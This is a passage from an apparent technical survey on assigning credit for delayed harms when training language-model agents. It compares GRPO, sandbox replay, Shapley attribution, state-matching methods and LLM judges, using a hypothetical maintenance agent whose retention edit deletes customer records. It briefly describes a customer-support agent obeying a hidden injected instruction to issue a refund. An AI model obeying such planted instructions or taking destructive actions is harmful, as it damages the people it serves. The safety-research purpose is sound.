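| 1 | 2.3-fold | about 77 | about 77 |
| 1/51 | 17.4-fold | 225 | 102 |

Across all densities, the gap followed a power law with an exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. In training, a signal 17 times cleaner only halved the number of updates, and without routine steps there was no reduction.

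That saving is also measured only in updates. For the training comparison, Pernot and Retault estimated the advantages by running the game onward eight times from every state the agent visited. At the lowest density an episode has 204 steps, so each episode needed more than 1,600 partial reruns. These take almost no resources in a toy game, but rerunning a server-maintenance job would take many. Pernot and Retault did not test a real language-model agent, and their game had no rare penalty, since a random player already gets a quarter of the doors right.

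The usual substitute for so many reruns is a critic, a model trained to estimate how well the episode will go from each state. A critic makes errors, and these put noise back into the routine steps. If $\sigma^2$ is the average noise per step that the errors add to the update, the gap becomes

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{step}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{uniform}}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}.$$

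As long as $\sigma^2$ is well below the decision density, the critic keeps nearly all of its advantage. For the maintenance agent, with a density of 0.03, a $\sigma^2$ of 0.03 would cut the gap by a factor of 1.4, and a $\sigma^2$ of 0.3 would cut it by a factor of 3.3. Once $\sigma^2$ is well above the density, a lower density no longer increases the gap, because the critic's errors dominate. When a delayed harm depends on fewer steps, step-level credit can therefore help more, but the critic must be more accurate to provide that benefit.

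The formula also assumes that the critic's errors average out. A critic that consistently assigned the penalty to the script call, because that is where the deletion happens, would violate this assumption. Even if its scores had little noise, training would discourage the wrong action, no matter how many episodes it used. Training with uniform credit is slower but does not have this bias.

### How many steps matter in real agents?

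In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring decision density in a language-model agent. They took 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks in which an agent searches the web. At each state they sampled different actions, let the agent finish without further randomness, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The choice of action had almost no effect in more than half of the states. It had a large effect in about 10%, where the standard deviation was above 0.4 on a reward between 0 and 1.

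These episodes were short, with about four states per task, and the reward was for a correct answer. A safety penalty may well depend on a smaller share of the actions, since many actions can affect whether a maintenance job succeeds but only one or two put the customer records at risk.

Shen and colleagues then trained an agent only on actions from the states that seemed to matter. It answered more accurately than an agent trained with GRPO, although they updated it on 72% fewer actions. To find those states with little compute, they looked for places where the agent was uncertain which action to take, since these tended to have a large effect. This shortcut is a problem for safety because an agent that sets the retention period to 0 nearly every time is not uncertain at step 6, so the method would tend to miss its most dangerous behavior.

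Because the noise averages out, a developer might simply collect more episodes. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried this as a control. Their own method spends extra runs on testing one short segment of an episode. The control added the same number of extra runs to GRPO and kept the uniform credit. Averaged over household tasks, online shopping and question answering, the results were:

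| Model | GRPO | GRPO with extra episodes | Extra runs spent on one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 54.1% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.1% | 59.8% | 64.4% |

The extra episodes produced no measurable improvement. But the budget for them was probably small, because the segment method generated only 2% to 17% more text per update than GRPO with the larger model. Noise falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so 17% more episodes would reduce it by only about 8%. The comparison shows that a small budget is better used to locate the important step than to run more episodes, but it does not establish what ten times as many episodes would do.

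*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The researchers used another model to judge whether each step made progress and added its score to GRPO's advantage. After the same number of training iterations, success was 90.0% instead of 66.3% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 72.2% instead of 59.1% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some of this gain may come from what the judging model had already learned about kitchens and shops rather than from dividing the credit more finely.

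### Rare harms leave most groups silent

Dilution weakens the signal, but a silent group, in which every episode ends the same way, has no signal. At a harm rate of 22%, only about 14% of groups of eight contain no harmful episode. At a harm rate of 1%, the share is $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

Fan et al. and Jung et al. both trained on 16 groups of eight episodes per update. At a 1% harm rate, about one group per update would carry any information about safety, and more than a quarter of updates would contain no such group. At 0.1%, about seven in eight updates would contain none. Larger groups help slowly, since even at a 1% harm rate a group needs 69 episodes for an even chance of including a harmful one.

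When all the safety scores in a group are identical, the differences between them are zero, so neither a heavier penalty nor scoring safety separately from the task has any effect.

Near misses in silent groups also go unpenalized. In the maintenance example, about one in five groups without a harmful ending contains an episode in which the agent made the edit and then happened to check the setting. The edit was dangerous even though nothing went wrong, so an exact step-level advantage would still give it −0.68, but GRPO gives it zero if the group is silent.

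The problem gets worse once training has partly succeeded. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the edit from 20% to 1%. The harm rate is now 5.9%, nearly all of it from other causes, and 62% of groups are silent. In 85% of the remaining harmful episodes, the agent left the setting alone, so the uniform penalty discourages the right choice at step 6. The average is still correct because the rare episodes with the edit are penalized heavily, but training has to estimate that average from far fewer informative episodes.

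Ordinary training can lose its signal in the opposite way, when tasks are so hard that every episode in a group fails. In the first iteration of Fan and colleagues' training, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Those groups could still affect the update through a small penalty for malformed actions, but they provided no signal about the task itself. Such groups tend to become less common as the agent improves and starts to succeed sometimes, whereas with rare harms, improvement leaves more groups without a signal.

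### Weighting steps by distance, or words by type

Discounting gives the steps different scores, but it penalises the script call more than the edit. With a factor of 0.95, the edit at step 6 gets 24% of the weight of the script call at step 34, because $0.95^{28} \approx 0.24$. With 0.99, it gets 75%. No factor below 1 can penalise the edit more than the script call, because the edit came first. Discounting also gives the heaviest weights to the six steps after the deletion, even though they cannot have caused it. A factor above 1 would have the opposite fault of penalising the first step most.

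Discounting also makes delayed harm count for less. Suppose the edit frees disk space and earns an immediate reward of 0.2, but raises the chance of losing the records by 0.85. Without discounting, the expected penalty of 0.85 outweighs the reward. If the loss is penalized at the final check, 34 steps later, a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks that penalty to 0.85 × 0.95³⁴, or about 0.15, so training would encourage the edit. A uniform penalty is noisy but would discourage the edit on average, whereas training on more episodes would not correct the error caused by discounting.

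Each step's tokens are also divided unevenly between the agent's reasoning and its action. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four environments, actions made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens models wrote before training. If each of the 40 maintenance steps has 200 tokens and 4% of them are the action, the command that changes the retention setting is 8 of 8,000 tokens.

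He and colleagues also looked for the tokens that carry information about the outcome. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they measured how uncertain a frozen copy of the model was about each token. Uncertainty about action tokens correlated with how much results varied between attempts at the same puzzle (0.54), but uncertainty about reasoning tokens did not. They therefore reduced the weight of reasoning tokens and raised that of uncertain action tokens. This improved the final success rate by an average of 34.6 percentage points over GRPO. Much of the gain came from stability, because GRPO with equal weights often reached a good policy and then lost it.

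Reasoning still needs some credit. When He and colleagues removed its weight entirely, training on WebShop eventually collapsed. The best setting kept 30% of the weight on WebShop and 10% in Sokoban. Keeping some weight on reasoning makes sense for safety too, since the decision to free disk space by deleting old records may appear there before the agent writes the command. But reweighting tokens cannot separate the edit from other actions, because the commands at steps 2, 6 and 34 still share the sign and size of one episode-level advantage, and the token weights depend on the model's uncertainty rather than on what the command did to the records.

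### What common openings contribute

GRPO is less uniform than its formula suggests when episodes begin with the same text. Suppose that three of the eight maintenance episodes are identical up to and including the edit, and that two then lose the records while the third keeps them by luck. The shared text receives −1.73 twice and +0.58 once, an average of −0.96. The third episode alone would have encouraged the edit, but the two negative scores outweigh its positive one. Text after the episodes diverge receives only its own episode's score.

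Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this holds in general. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer. They show that GRPO's update is the same as if such a model had scored each shared opening by the average reward of the episodes that begin with it. The proof assumes that training weights every token equally and uses each batch for a single update. In effect, the group already contains a few reruns from the point where its members diverge, without extra sampling.

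They then checked how often openings overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Of the groups of six, 99.8% had at least some overlap, and the shared portion grew as the model became more consistent. This may help less for agents, because the texts must match token for token, including the tool results the agent has read. One differently worded thought at step 1 ends the overlap long before the edit at step 6.

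Penalizing shared openings can also make good episodes less likely. If most episodes with a certain opening end badly, GRPO discourages that opening once for every episode that contains it, including in episodes that would have ended well. Sullivan and Koller built a small test in which the best path shared its first move with bad ones. In all five runs of one configuration, the model trained with GRPO found the best path early but had stopped taking it by the end of training. When they counted each shared opening only once, the model took the best path about 75% of the time. Similarly, if a maintenance agent usually inspects the retention setting just before making the harmful edit, training may discourage the inspection before the agent learns to inspect the setting without changing it.

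### One warning per episode

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) found that feedback on whole episodes can work as well as feedback on steps. Gallego placed language models in small grid worlds with a hidden hazard, such as a box that the agent must not push into a corner. After every three episodes, the model read what had happened and wrote rules for its next attempts. In one version the warnings identified the dangerous step, while in the other they referred only to the episode as a whole.

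He compared the two versions in three grid worlds with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both led to safe behaviour by the third and last round, though episode-level warnings sometimes took a round longer. In a boat-racing game, the agent with episode-level warnings went around the track the wrong way in the second round, collected 45 warnings, and then corrected itself. The episode-level feedback contained slightly more than one bit of information, since the prompt included the number of warnings an episode had triggered.

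Gallego never changed the model's weights. The model assigned credit by writing a reflection, in which it could compare whole episodes and use what it already knew about boxes and corners to guess which move was dangerous. A policy-gradient update has no such step, so the same episode-level warning would lower the probability of every move in the episode. Credit assignment was also easier than in the maintenance job, because the successful runs took 20 steps or fewer and the danger signal responded to each action immediately. Gallego lists delayed feedback among the conditions he did not test.

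## How does replay in a sandbox find the causal step?

The final check cannot distinguish the edit at step 6 from the other 39 steps of a harmful episode. A developer can distinguish them by repeatedly returning to a point in the episode, letting the agent act again, and counting how often the records are lost. This has to happen in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where a deletion does no damage. The developer can then measure rates such as the 22% and 90% assumed in the maintenance example.

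### The procedure

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a direct version of the method. With some detail added for an environment that has lasting state, it works as follows:

1. Record the run, including every message, tool call and tool result, and save the state of the environment before each step.
2. Pick a step $k$. Restore the agent and the environment to the moment before it, so that all earlier steps keep their recorded actions.
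3. Let the agent choose again at step $k$, or replace its action with another one.
4. Let the same agent continue to the end and apply the final check. Do this $K$ times with fresh random draws.
5. Divide the number of harmful endings by $K$, put a confidence interval around the result, and compare it with the original run.
6. Repeat for the other steps.

Suppose $K$ is 20. Redrawing step 6 might give 4 harmful endings, a rate of 20% with a 95% interval from 8% to 42%. Redrawing step 7, when the edit is already in place, might give 18, a rate of 90% with an interval from 70% to 97%. The intervals don't overlap, so twenty continuations per step are enough to show that step 6 made harm more likely. These are Wilson intervals, which Shah uses for harm rates. They stay sensible even when nearly all continuations end the same way.

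Causal Agent Replay offers five ways to intervene on a step:

| Intervention | What changes | In the maintenance episode |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The agent chooses again, with nothing else altered | The agent decides afresh whether to make the edit |
| Action | The analyst dictates the action | The setting stays at 30 days |
| Observation | The analyst replaces a tool result | The reply to the edit warns that customer records will expire |
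| Context | The analyst edits the message history | A request to free disk space disappears |
| Policy | Another model takes over from this step | A more cautious agent finishes the job |

Shah bases attribution on resampling because it doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent should have done. Dictating the action measures causal credit against a stated reference. The other interventions help explain a bad decision. For example, in Shah's demonstration, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and issues the refund. Removing the instruction from the history would test whether it caused the agent to do so.

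### Why early routine steps look guilty

Redrawing any of steps 1 to 6 lowers the harm rate to about 22%, because the agent gets another chance to leave the setting alone, while redrawing any of steps 7 to 34 leaves the rate at about 90%. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Depending on $K$, that step is either the edit at step 6 or the script call at step 34, where the agent has a 10% chance of checking the setting first.

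Suppose the analyst treats the original ending as a fixed harm rate of 100% and computes a 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the $K$ results at random. This interval excludes zero once four continuations have saved the records. The chances of each answer are then:

| Continuations per step | Rule returns step 6 | Rule returns a routine step from 7 to 33 | Rule returns step 34 |
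|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 20 | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| 50 | under 1% | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

With 10 continuations the rule usually returns the edit, and with 100 it nearly always returns the script call. In between, it often returns a step that did nothing, because redrawing any step from 7 to 33 also gives the agent another chance to check at step 34. With 27 such steps, some usually cross the threshold by luck before step 34 does. Redrawing these steps has a real effect, so a stricter threshold would only move the problem to larger $K$.

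Step 34 was the last step at which the harm could still have been prevented, but it is a poor place to put the whole penalty because the agent's choice there raised the chance of harm by only 10 percentage points.

Comparing neighbouring steps avoids the problem. Let $H_k$ be the harm rate when the agent redraws step $k$. The rate after the original action at step $k$ is the same as the rate when the agent redraws step $k+1$, so if the environment itself adds no randomness, the advantage of that action is

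$$A_k = H_k - H_{k+1}.$$

This gives the same advantages as before, −0.68 for the edit, −0.10 for the script call and zero for the routine steps. Running more continuations makes these estimates more precise but does not shift blame from one step to another.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on real coding agents. It restarted failed runs from intermediate states, plotted the agent's chance of success after each step, and called the largest drop the decisive step. For the maintenance episode, the edit would account for 0.68 of the 0.78 lost, or 87%, and the unchecked script call for the other 13%.

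The largest drop can also be hard to identify, because the biggest of many noisy drops is often partly luck and tends to shrink when measured again. The drop that Shen and colleagues finally selected had at least 32 continuations on both sides in only 13 of the 47 runs. In the other 34, the drop they had retested shrank, and one they had not retested became the largest.

The rule can also miss harmful actions that the agent usually takes, because an action's advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to take it. If the agent made the edit 90% of the time, the largest drop would move from step 6 to step 34. To detect a dangerous habit like this, the analyst has to force a different action at step 6, since the agent will rarely choose one itself.

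### Sharing the harm between two steps

Neighbouring differences divide a joint harm according to the order of events. In the variant where the loss requires both the edit and switching off the backups, the edit receives 0.16 of the harm and the switch-off receives 0.80.

Shapley values, a credit-sharing method from game theory, remove this dependence on order. Let $v(S)$ be the harm rate when the steps in a set $S$ keep their original actions and the agent redraws all the others. The analyst starts with an empty $S$, adds steps one at a time, and records how much each addition raises $v(S)$. A step's Shapley value is the average increase from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

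The harm rate is 4% with neither mistake held in place, 20% with either one alone, and 100% with both. Each mistake therefore raises the rate by 16 percentage points if it comes first in the order and 80 if it comes second, an average of 48. The two averages add up to 96 points, the full rise from 4% to 100%.

In the original episode, the edit gets 0.72 and the script call gets 0.06, compared with 0.68 and 0.10 from neighbouring differences. The script call gets less because it comes before the edit in half of the orders, and running the script unchecked is nearly harmless without the edit.

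Shah tested the estimator on an artificial three-step model in which harm occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total to be shared among the steps was 0.91, which implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The exact shares are therefore 0.455, 0.455 and 0. Shah's estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a total of 0.909. In another three-step model, the point-of-commitment rule correctly identified the middle step, which decided the outcome.

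These tests show that the software can recover causes that its author planted, in models where redrawing a step is a simple random draw. Shah's agent demonstrations used mocked tools, which imitate real ones without side effects, and the paper treats real side effects as out of scope. The software has therefore not been tested on a delayed harm that passes through a live database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah doesn't report how often a replayed run matches the original.

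Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Forty steps have more than a trillion subsets, so Shah samples random orders. Each order needs 41 harm rates, and 100 orders with 10 continuations per rate would take 41,000 runs. Some combinations may not make sense, such as when step 20 must open a file that the agent never created because step 15 was redrawn. The computation may be worthwhile for a developer investigating an incident. It is less useful for training, because over many episodes the advantage already discourages both mistakes.

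### What the sandbox must restore

The harm will recur in the sandbox only if the sandbox contains everything that connects the edit to the deletion. For the maintenance server, that could include:

| Part of the state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Files and settings | The retention period returns to 30 days, or stays at 0 when it should not |
| Database | There are no old records for the script to delete |
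| Running programs and their memory | A program keeps using a retention period it read earlier |
| Clock | Records are too young, or too old, for the script to treat them as expired |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly clean-up that would have done the damage never runs |
| Outside services | A backup provider or cloud interface gives a different answer |
| Random-number generators | Tools fail at different moments than in the original run |

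Most of these gaps make the edit look safer than it was. If the harm came from a nightly job and the sandbox has no scheduler, the records survive every continuation and replay identifies no step as the cause. A simple control is to replay the recorded actions unchanged and check that the records are lost again.

Restoring only the files is common but often insufficient. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands return to an earlier state with Git, a version-control tool. Git undoes changes to files but leaves running programs as they are. The paper's own system saves and restores the file system and the memory of running programs together.

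Another approach is to start from a fresh copy and repeat every recorded command. Shen and colleagues did this and compared each result with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs (74%) and discarded the rest, which printed other values that varied from one execution to the next. If delayed harms often involve timing or outside services, discarding such runs could remove many of the cases that matter most for safety.

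Comparing restored copies with one another is not enough to check that a snapshot captured the full state. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment with randomly failing tools, five copies restored from the same snapshot and started from the same random seed agreed with each other in all 24 states, including those where they all differed from the original run. Only a comparison with a separately executed run revealed the missing part of the state.

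Outside services are harder to restore, because nobody can take back a sent email or a completed payment. Shen and colleagues ran their agents without network access. Others simulate the services, but a simulation that accepts every request may hide the harm it is supposed to reproduce.

Pasting the recorded text into a language model as a new prompt may not restore the model's original internal state, though many replay methods assume it does. The text is identical, but small rounding differences can change the probabilities of the next words. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects the credit given to single tokens in solutions to mathematics problems. It compared estimates from pasted text with estimates from the model's saved internal state, checking whether each token's credit was positive, negative or zero. Repeated estimates from the saved state disagreed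 for 9% to 23% of the tokens, and pasting the text raised the disagreement rate by 14 to 28 percentage points.

The errors showed no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out in averages over many steps, but they are more likely to affect rules that use a threshold to pick out a single step. The whole effect disappeared when Matteson switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on which other requests the computer is processing. He did not test agents, whose longer episodes give small differences more room to grow.

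### The cost, and cheaper searches

Redrawing all 40 steps takes $40K$ continuations. A continuation from step $k$ runs for $41-k$ steps, so the total is $820K$ agent steps, as many as in $20.5K$ complete episodes. With $K = 20$, replaying one harmful episode takes as many steps as running 410 new ones. At a harm rate of 22%, a training batch of 128 episodes would contain about 28 harmful ones, and replaying them all for a single update would take as many steps as running about 11,500 episodes.

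*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute continuations take for agents that repair a small simulated computer network in at most ten turns. One GPU could run 618 continuations an hour from late turns but about 18 an hour from the first three. Measuring the value of every action in the paper's 4,500 episodes would have taken 114,520 continuations and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. Delayed harms tend to need the slower continuations from early turns, because that is where their causes are.

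They also found that replay can miss harm completely. They selected 102 actions by one agent that were known to have repaired or broken something, and ran four continuations from the states before and after each. All 19 actions that broke something scored zero. The agent was already failing from most of these states, so breaking another part of the network could not lower its success rate. Replay would miss the effect of the edit in the same way if the maintenance agent nearly always lost the records by some other route.

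Labarta and colleagues instead built an exact model of the network and counted the broken parts before and after each action. This needed no continuations, and the model correctly predicted the network's real connections in 98.2% of turns. A comparable check for the maintenance agent would read the retention setting after every step. It would take little compute and catch the edit immediately, but someone would have to know in advance that this setting was dangerous.

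Bisection reduces the number of continuations needed without requiring such knowledge. The analyst measures the harm rate at a few widely spaced steps, finds two neighboring ones between which the rate jumps, and keeps testing the midpoint until the jump is narrowed to a single step. Shen and colleagues started with eight continuations at every fifth step, searched any gap where the success rate changed by at least 25 percentage points, and then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.

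In the maintenance episode, this schedule would find a jump between steps 5 and 10, test the states after steps 7 and 6, and identify step 6. It would take 136 continuations if noise triggered no further searches, whereas running 32 continuations at each of the 40 steps would take 1,280. On real runs, which averaged 61 steps, Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per failure. That total includes extra tests, some of them to establish when a run had become hopeless.

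The search would miss step 34, because a change of 10 points is below the threshold. It can also fail when the harm rate rises gradually rather than in one jump, or when it goes up and down. If the agent sets the retention period to 0 at step 6, restores it at step 15 and sets it to 0 again at step 25, a search that only compares the beginning with the end may return either step 6 or step 25.

A simple bisection must succeed in one case. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on web agents, considers whether any sequence of actions could still complete the task. If the environment is deterministic and the task can be completed at the start, a failed run has exactly one step at which success becomes impossible. Success stays impossible after that step, so bisection would find it among 40 steps in about six tests.

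However, this test requires knowing what the best possible agent could do. That agent could restore the setting at any time before the script runs, so the first fatal step in the maintenance episode is step 34. The simple search is reliable here because it tests for something different, and its result would leave the edit unpunished.

A third way to save effort is to delete steps instead of redrawing them. *VERSE* (2026) describes replaying coding runs in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, with only some of the original steps. A reduced run counts as a match if it fails the same tests. Of 235 reduced runs, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's own edits, while the other five reproduced the failure without any. In the maintenance episode, this method would probably rule out the routine steps and leave the edit and the script call, but it would not divide the blame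 between those two.

### Turning replays into training scores

A developer can train on replayed results by giving each step its own advantage, $H_k - H_{k+1}$, instead of using GRPO's single advantage for the whole episode. With 20 continuations per step, the random error in a routine step's advantage is around 0.1, and this error averages out over many episodes.

If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, replay can also compare the alternatives directly. *ASCT* (2026) restores the state before a choice, tries other permitted actions and runs the episode to its end after each one. It then scores the action the agent took against the agent's average.

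The scores go out of date as the agent changes, because they depend on how it behaves after the replayed step. Each new batch therefore needs new replays, and much of the research tries to get step-level scores with few or no replays.

#### Comparing episodes that reach the same state

Episodes in a GRPO group sometimes pass through the same state and then take different actions. They already contain a comparison similar to a replay, at no extra cost. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. It collects all the actions taken from a given state and compares the discounted reward that followed each one with the average for that state. This gives a step-level advantage $A^S$, which GiGPO adds to the usual episode-level advantage $A^E$:

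$$A = A^E + \omega A^S.$$

The researchers set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

For example, eight maintenance episodes might all reach the same state before step 6. Two make the edit and lose the records, while six leave the setting alone and keep them. Without discounting or division by the standard deviation, the step-level score is −0.75 for the edit and +0.25 for leaving the setting alone. If the two harmful episodes continue through the same states, their later steps get a step-level score of zero, because both lost the records. But the episode-level score of −0.75 still applies to every step in those episodes. In total, the edit gets −1.5 and the later routine steps get −0.75, so GiGPO penalizes the edit twice as much as the later steps but still penalizes them.

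On ordinary tasks, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 72.8% under GRPO to 86.1% on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. The additional calculations took about half a second in a training iteration of roughly six minutes. Dropping the episode-level score substantially reduced success, so removing it isn't a good way to avoid penalizing routine steps.

These environments suit GiGPO because agents keep returning to the same rooms and web pages. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld occurred more than once. On a server, two episodes are less likely to reach exactly the same state, and if no states match, GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO.

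A false match would be worse for safety. If the method identified states by the latest tool result, a directory listing after step 6 would look the same whether the retention period was 0 or 30, so the method would group harmful and safe episodes together. It would then attribute the harm to whatever the agent did next in the harmful episodes. The description of a state must include the setting that causes the harm, even when the latest tool result doesn't show it.

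*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes each state in more detail. Its method, Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo, arranges the episodes in a group as a tree that branches where their actions differ. For coding tasks, it summarises a state by the files the agent has viewed, a short code identifying each edit, and the test results. Two agents that read the same files in a different order are in the same state, but two that made different edits are not. An edit to a configuration file would therefore remain visible in every later state, but a setting changed through a database command might not, unless someone extended the summary.

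RTMC scores an action in a given state by taking the average reward of the episodes that took that action there and subtracting the average reward of all episodes that reached the state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this is essentially the same estimate as GiGPO's step-level score. If several episodes take the same action, it makes little difference whether the method averages their scores first or the training update adds them up.

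The model trained with RTMC solved 52.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the same model trained with GRPO solved 49.0%. Some of the gain came from small rewards for valid actions and for running tests, since GRPO with similar rewards solved 50.4%. The remaining difference is nine problems, and the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

With eight episodes per problem, most states occurred only once, so there was nothing to compare them with. An action in such a state would get an advantage of zero. Wang and colleagues fill the gap by mixing the state's value with the average for the group, giving the average two-thirds of the weight. For a state seen once, with episode reward $R$ and group average $m$, the advantage becomes

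$$R - \frac{R + 2m}{3} = \frac{2}{3}(R - m).$$

Apart from discounting and the small extra rewards, this is two-thirds of the uniform penalty. It evidently helps, since without it the model solved only 49.7% of the problems. But with it, most steps of a harmful episode would still share the blame.

Neither GiGPO nor RTMC can evaluate an action that no episode in the group took, but a replay can force that action. When the agent makes the edit 20% of the time, about 83% of groups of eight episodes contain both choices at step 6, compared with fewer than 8% of groups when it makes the edit 1% of the time.

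#### Replaying a random sample of decisions

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, keep the real replays but run far fewer of them. Their method, PCCC-RL (for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), trains a small model to predict the credit of every action and uses replays to correct its mistakes. For a selected action, it restores the state twice, runs the original action in one branch and an alternative in the other, and lets the same agent finish both. If $d$ is the predicted credit, $D$ the measured difference between the two final scores, and $q$ the probability of selecting the action for replay, the corrected credit is

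$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the action was replayed and 0 if not.

Suppose the model predicts a credit of −0.30 for the edit, its true value compared with leaving the setting alone is −0.85, and the method replays one such action in ten. In the nine cases out of ten without a replay, the edit keeps its score of −0.30. When the edit is replayed, the method multiplies the correction by 10, so the score averages −0.30 + 10 × (−0.85 + 0.30) = −5.80. The mean over all cases is 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.1 × (−5.80) = −0.85, which matches the true value.

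The drawback is a noisier update. A single replay in which only the edited branch loses the records gives a score of −7.3, and one in which both branches end the same way gives +2.7. Better predictions make the corrections smaller, but chance differences between the two branches remain. The method therefore runs more replays where it expects large prediction errors to affect the update, and fewer where replays need more resources.

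The alternative must be chosen without looking at the action it will be compared with. Otherwise, even accurate comparisons can train the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose a helper model is shown the edit and proposes a retention period of 1 day, which loses the records just as often, so the edit gets a credit of zero. When the helper is shown the agent leaving the setting alone, it proposes making a backup first, which removes the remaining 5% risk. Leaving the setting alone then gets a credit of −0.05, and training favours the edit. Corrections written for a particular mistake can help with diagnosis, but they are unsafe as a training baseline.

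Meng and colleagues first tested the estimates in an artificial environment where they could calculate every possible future. Replay reduced the typical error in the credit from 0.116 to 0.067. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require facts from several passages, counting an answer as correct only if its supporting evidence was complete:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
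|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Same amount of replay, used to train a step-scoring model | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

All three methods generated the same number of tokens, including those in the replays. PCCC-RL took 138 accelerator-hours, compared with about 120 for an ordinary method without replay. When the researchers instead held the amount of original training data fixed, replay roughly doubled the computation. On MuSiQue, however, replaying actions uniformly at random did better than choosing them selectively at the largest computing budget they compared.

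The final score also has to be reliable. In a test that corrupted 20% of the checker's labels, performance on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, because replay accurately measures an action's effect on the wrong score.

These episodes had at most 16 actions, and the tools searched a fixed collection of text, which is far easier to restore than a company's server. The training also set limits on unsupported claims and attempts to read the answer key, but Meng and colleagues used replay only to assign credit for correct answers. For the two kinds of misconduct, they assigned each action the penalty for the rest of the episode minus a predicted penalty, so the experiment did not test replay as a way to assign safety penalties.

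## Can a model name the causal step by reading the transcript?

Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the causal step avoids the many continuations and the restorable environment that replay requires. In the maintenance episode, redrawing all 40 steps with 20 continuations each takes 16,400 agent steps, while a judge (a model that assesses another model's work) answers in one call. Canale and Soulis gave judges failed runs that averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens. Depending on the model, the judges wrote between roughly 1,100 and 42,000 tokens of reasoning per run. This takes little enough computation that a developer could use a judge on every harmful episode in a training batch, including those whose environment nobody can restore.

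The model's answer is only a prediction, and the transcript sometimes lacks the information needed to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Before training on such answers, a developer needs to know how often they are right.

### Agreement with human labels

Research on this question began to grow quickly in 2025 with Who&When, the set of labelled failures mentioned earlier. It contains 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 longer runs, averaging 52 turns, by a hand-designed team. A judge gets credit only for naming the exact step the annotators marked. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected the published results in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. The best scores in the original Who&When paper were 25.4% on the short runs and 8.6% on the long ones.

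AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task, improved on both. Its developers created some labelled failures by counterfactual replay and others by injecting faults into runs, then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Later methods include RAFFLES and SOAP. RAFFLES has one model propose a step and another evaluate the proposal. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses SOAP to score steps from a model's internal activations.

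| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step (short runs) or the last step (long runs) | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Best result in the original paper | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3%, or 42.9% if given the correct answer to the task | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a single prompt | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | 48.4% | 22.4% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

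These rows are only roughly comparable. The SOAP figures, for example, come from half of the runs, 29 of them long. Results also depend on who runs the test. CHIEF, a method that builds a graph of causes from the log, scored 29.3% on the long runs in its own paper, 19.0% in *TRAJDEBUG*'s comparison, and at most 14.9% in the one by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues. Still, a general-purpose model with one prompt now does better than the tracer trained for this task, so much of the progress probably comes from better models.

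The labels are also open to dispute. Canale and Soulis point out that annotators use judgement to choose a step, so a judge that names a different but equally valid place to repair the run is marked wrong.

Jin and colleagues studied why the task is hard for methods that use a model's internal activations. They found little separation between the activations at the labelled step and those at other steps. They then trained an encoder to separate the two, using 1,496 failed runs with labelled steps and 1,044 successful ones. The encoder beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison by 5.7 percentage points on the short runs and 9.2 on the long ones, but it depends on those step labels.

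### Many errors, one cause

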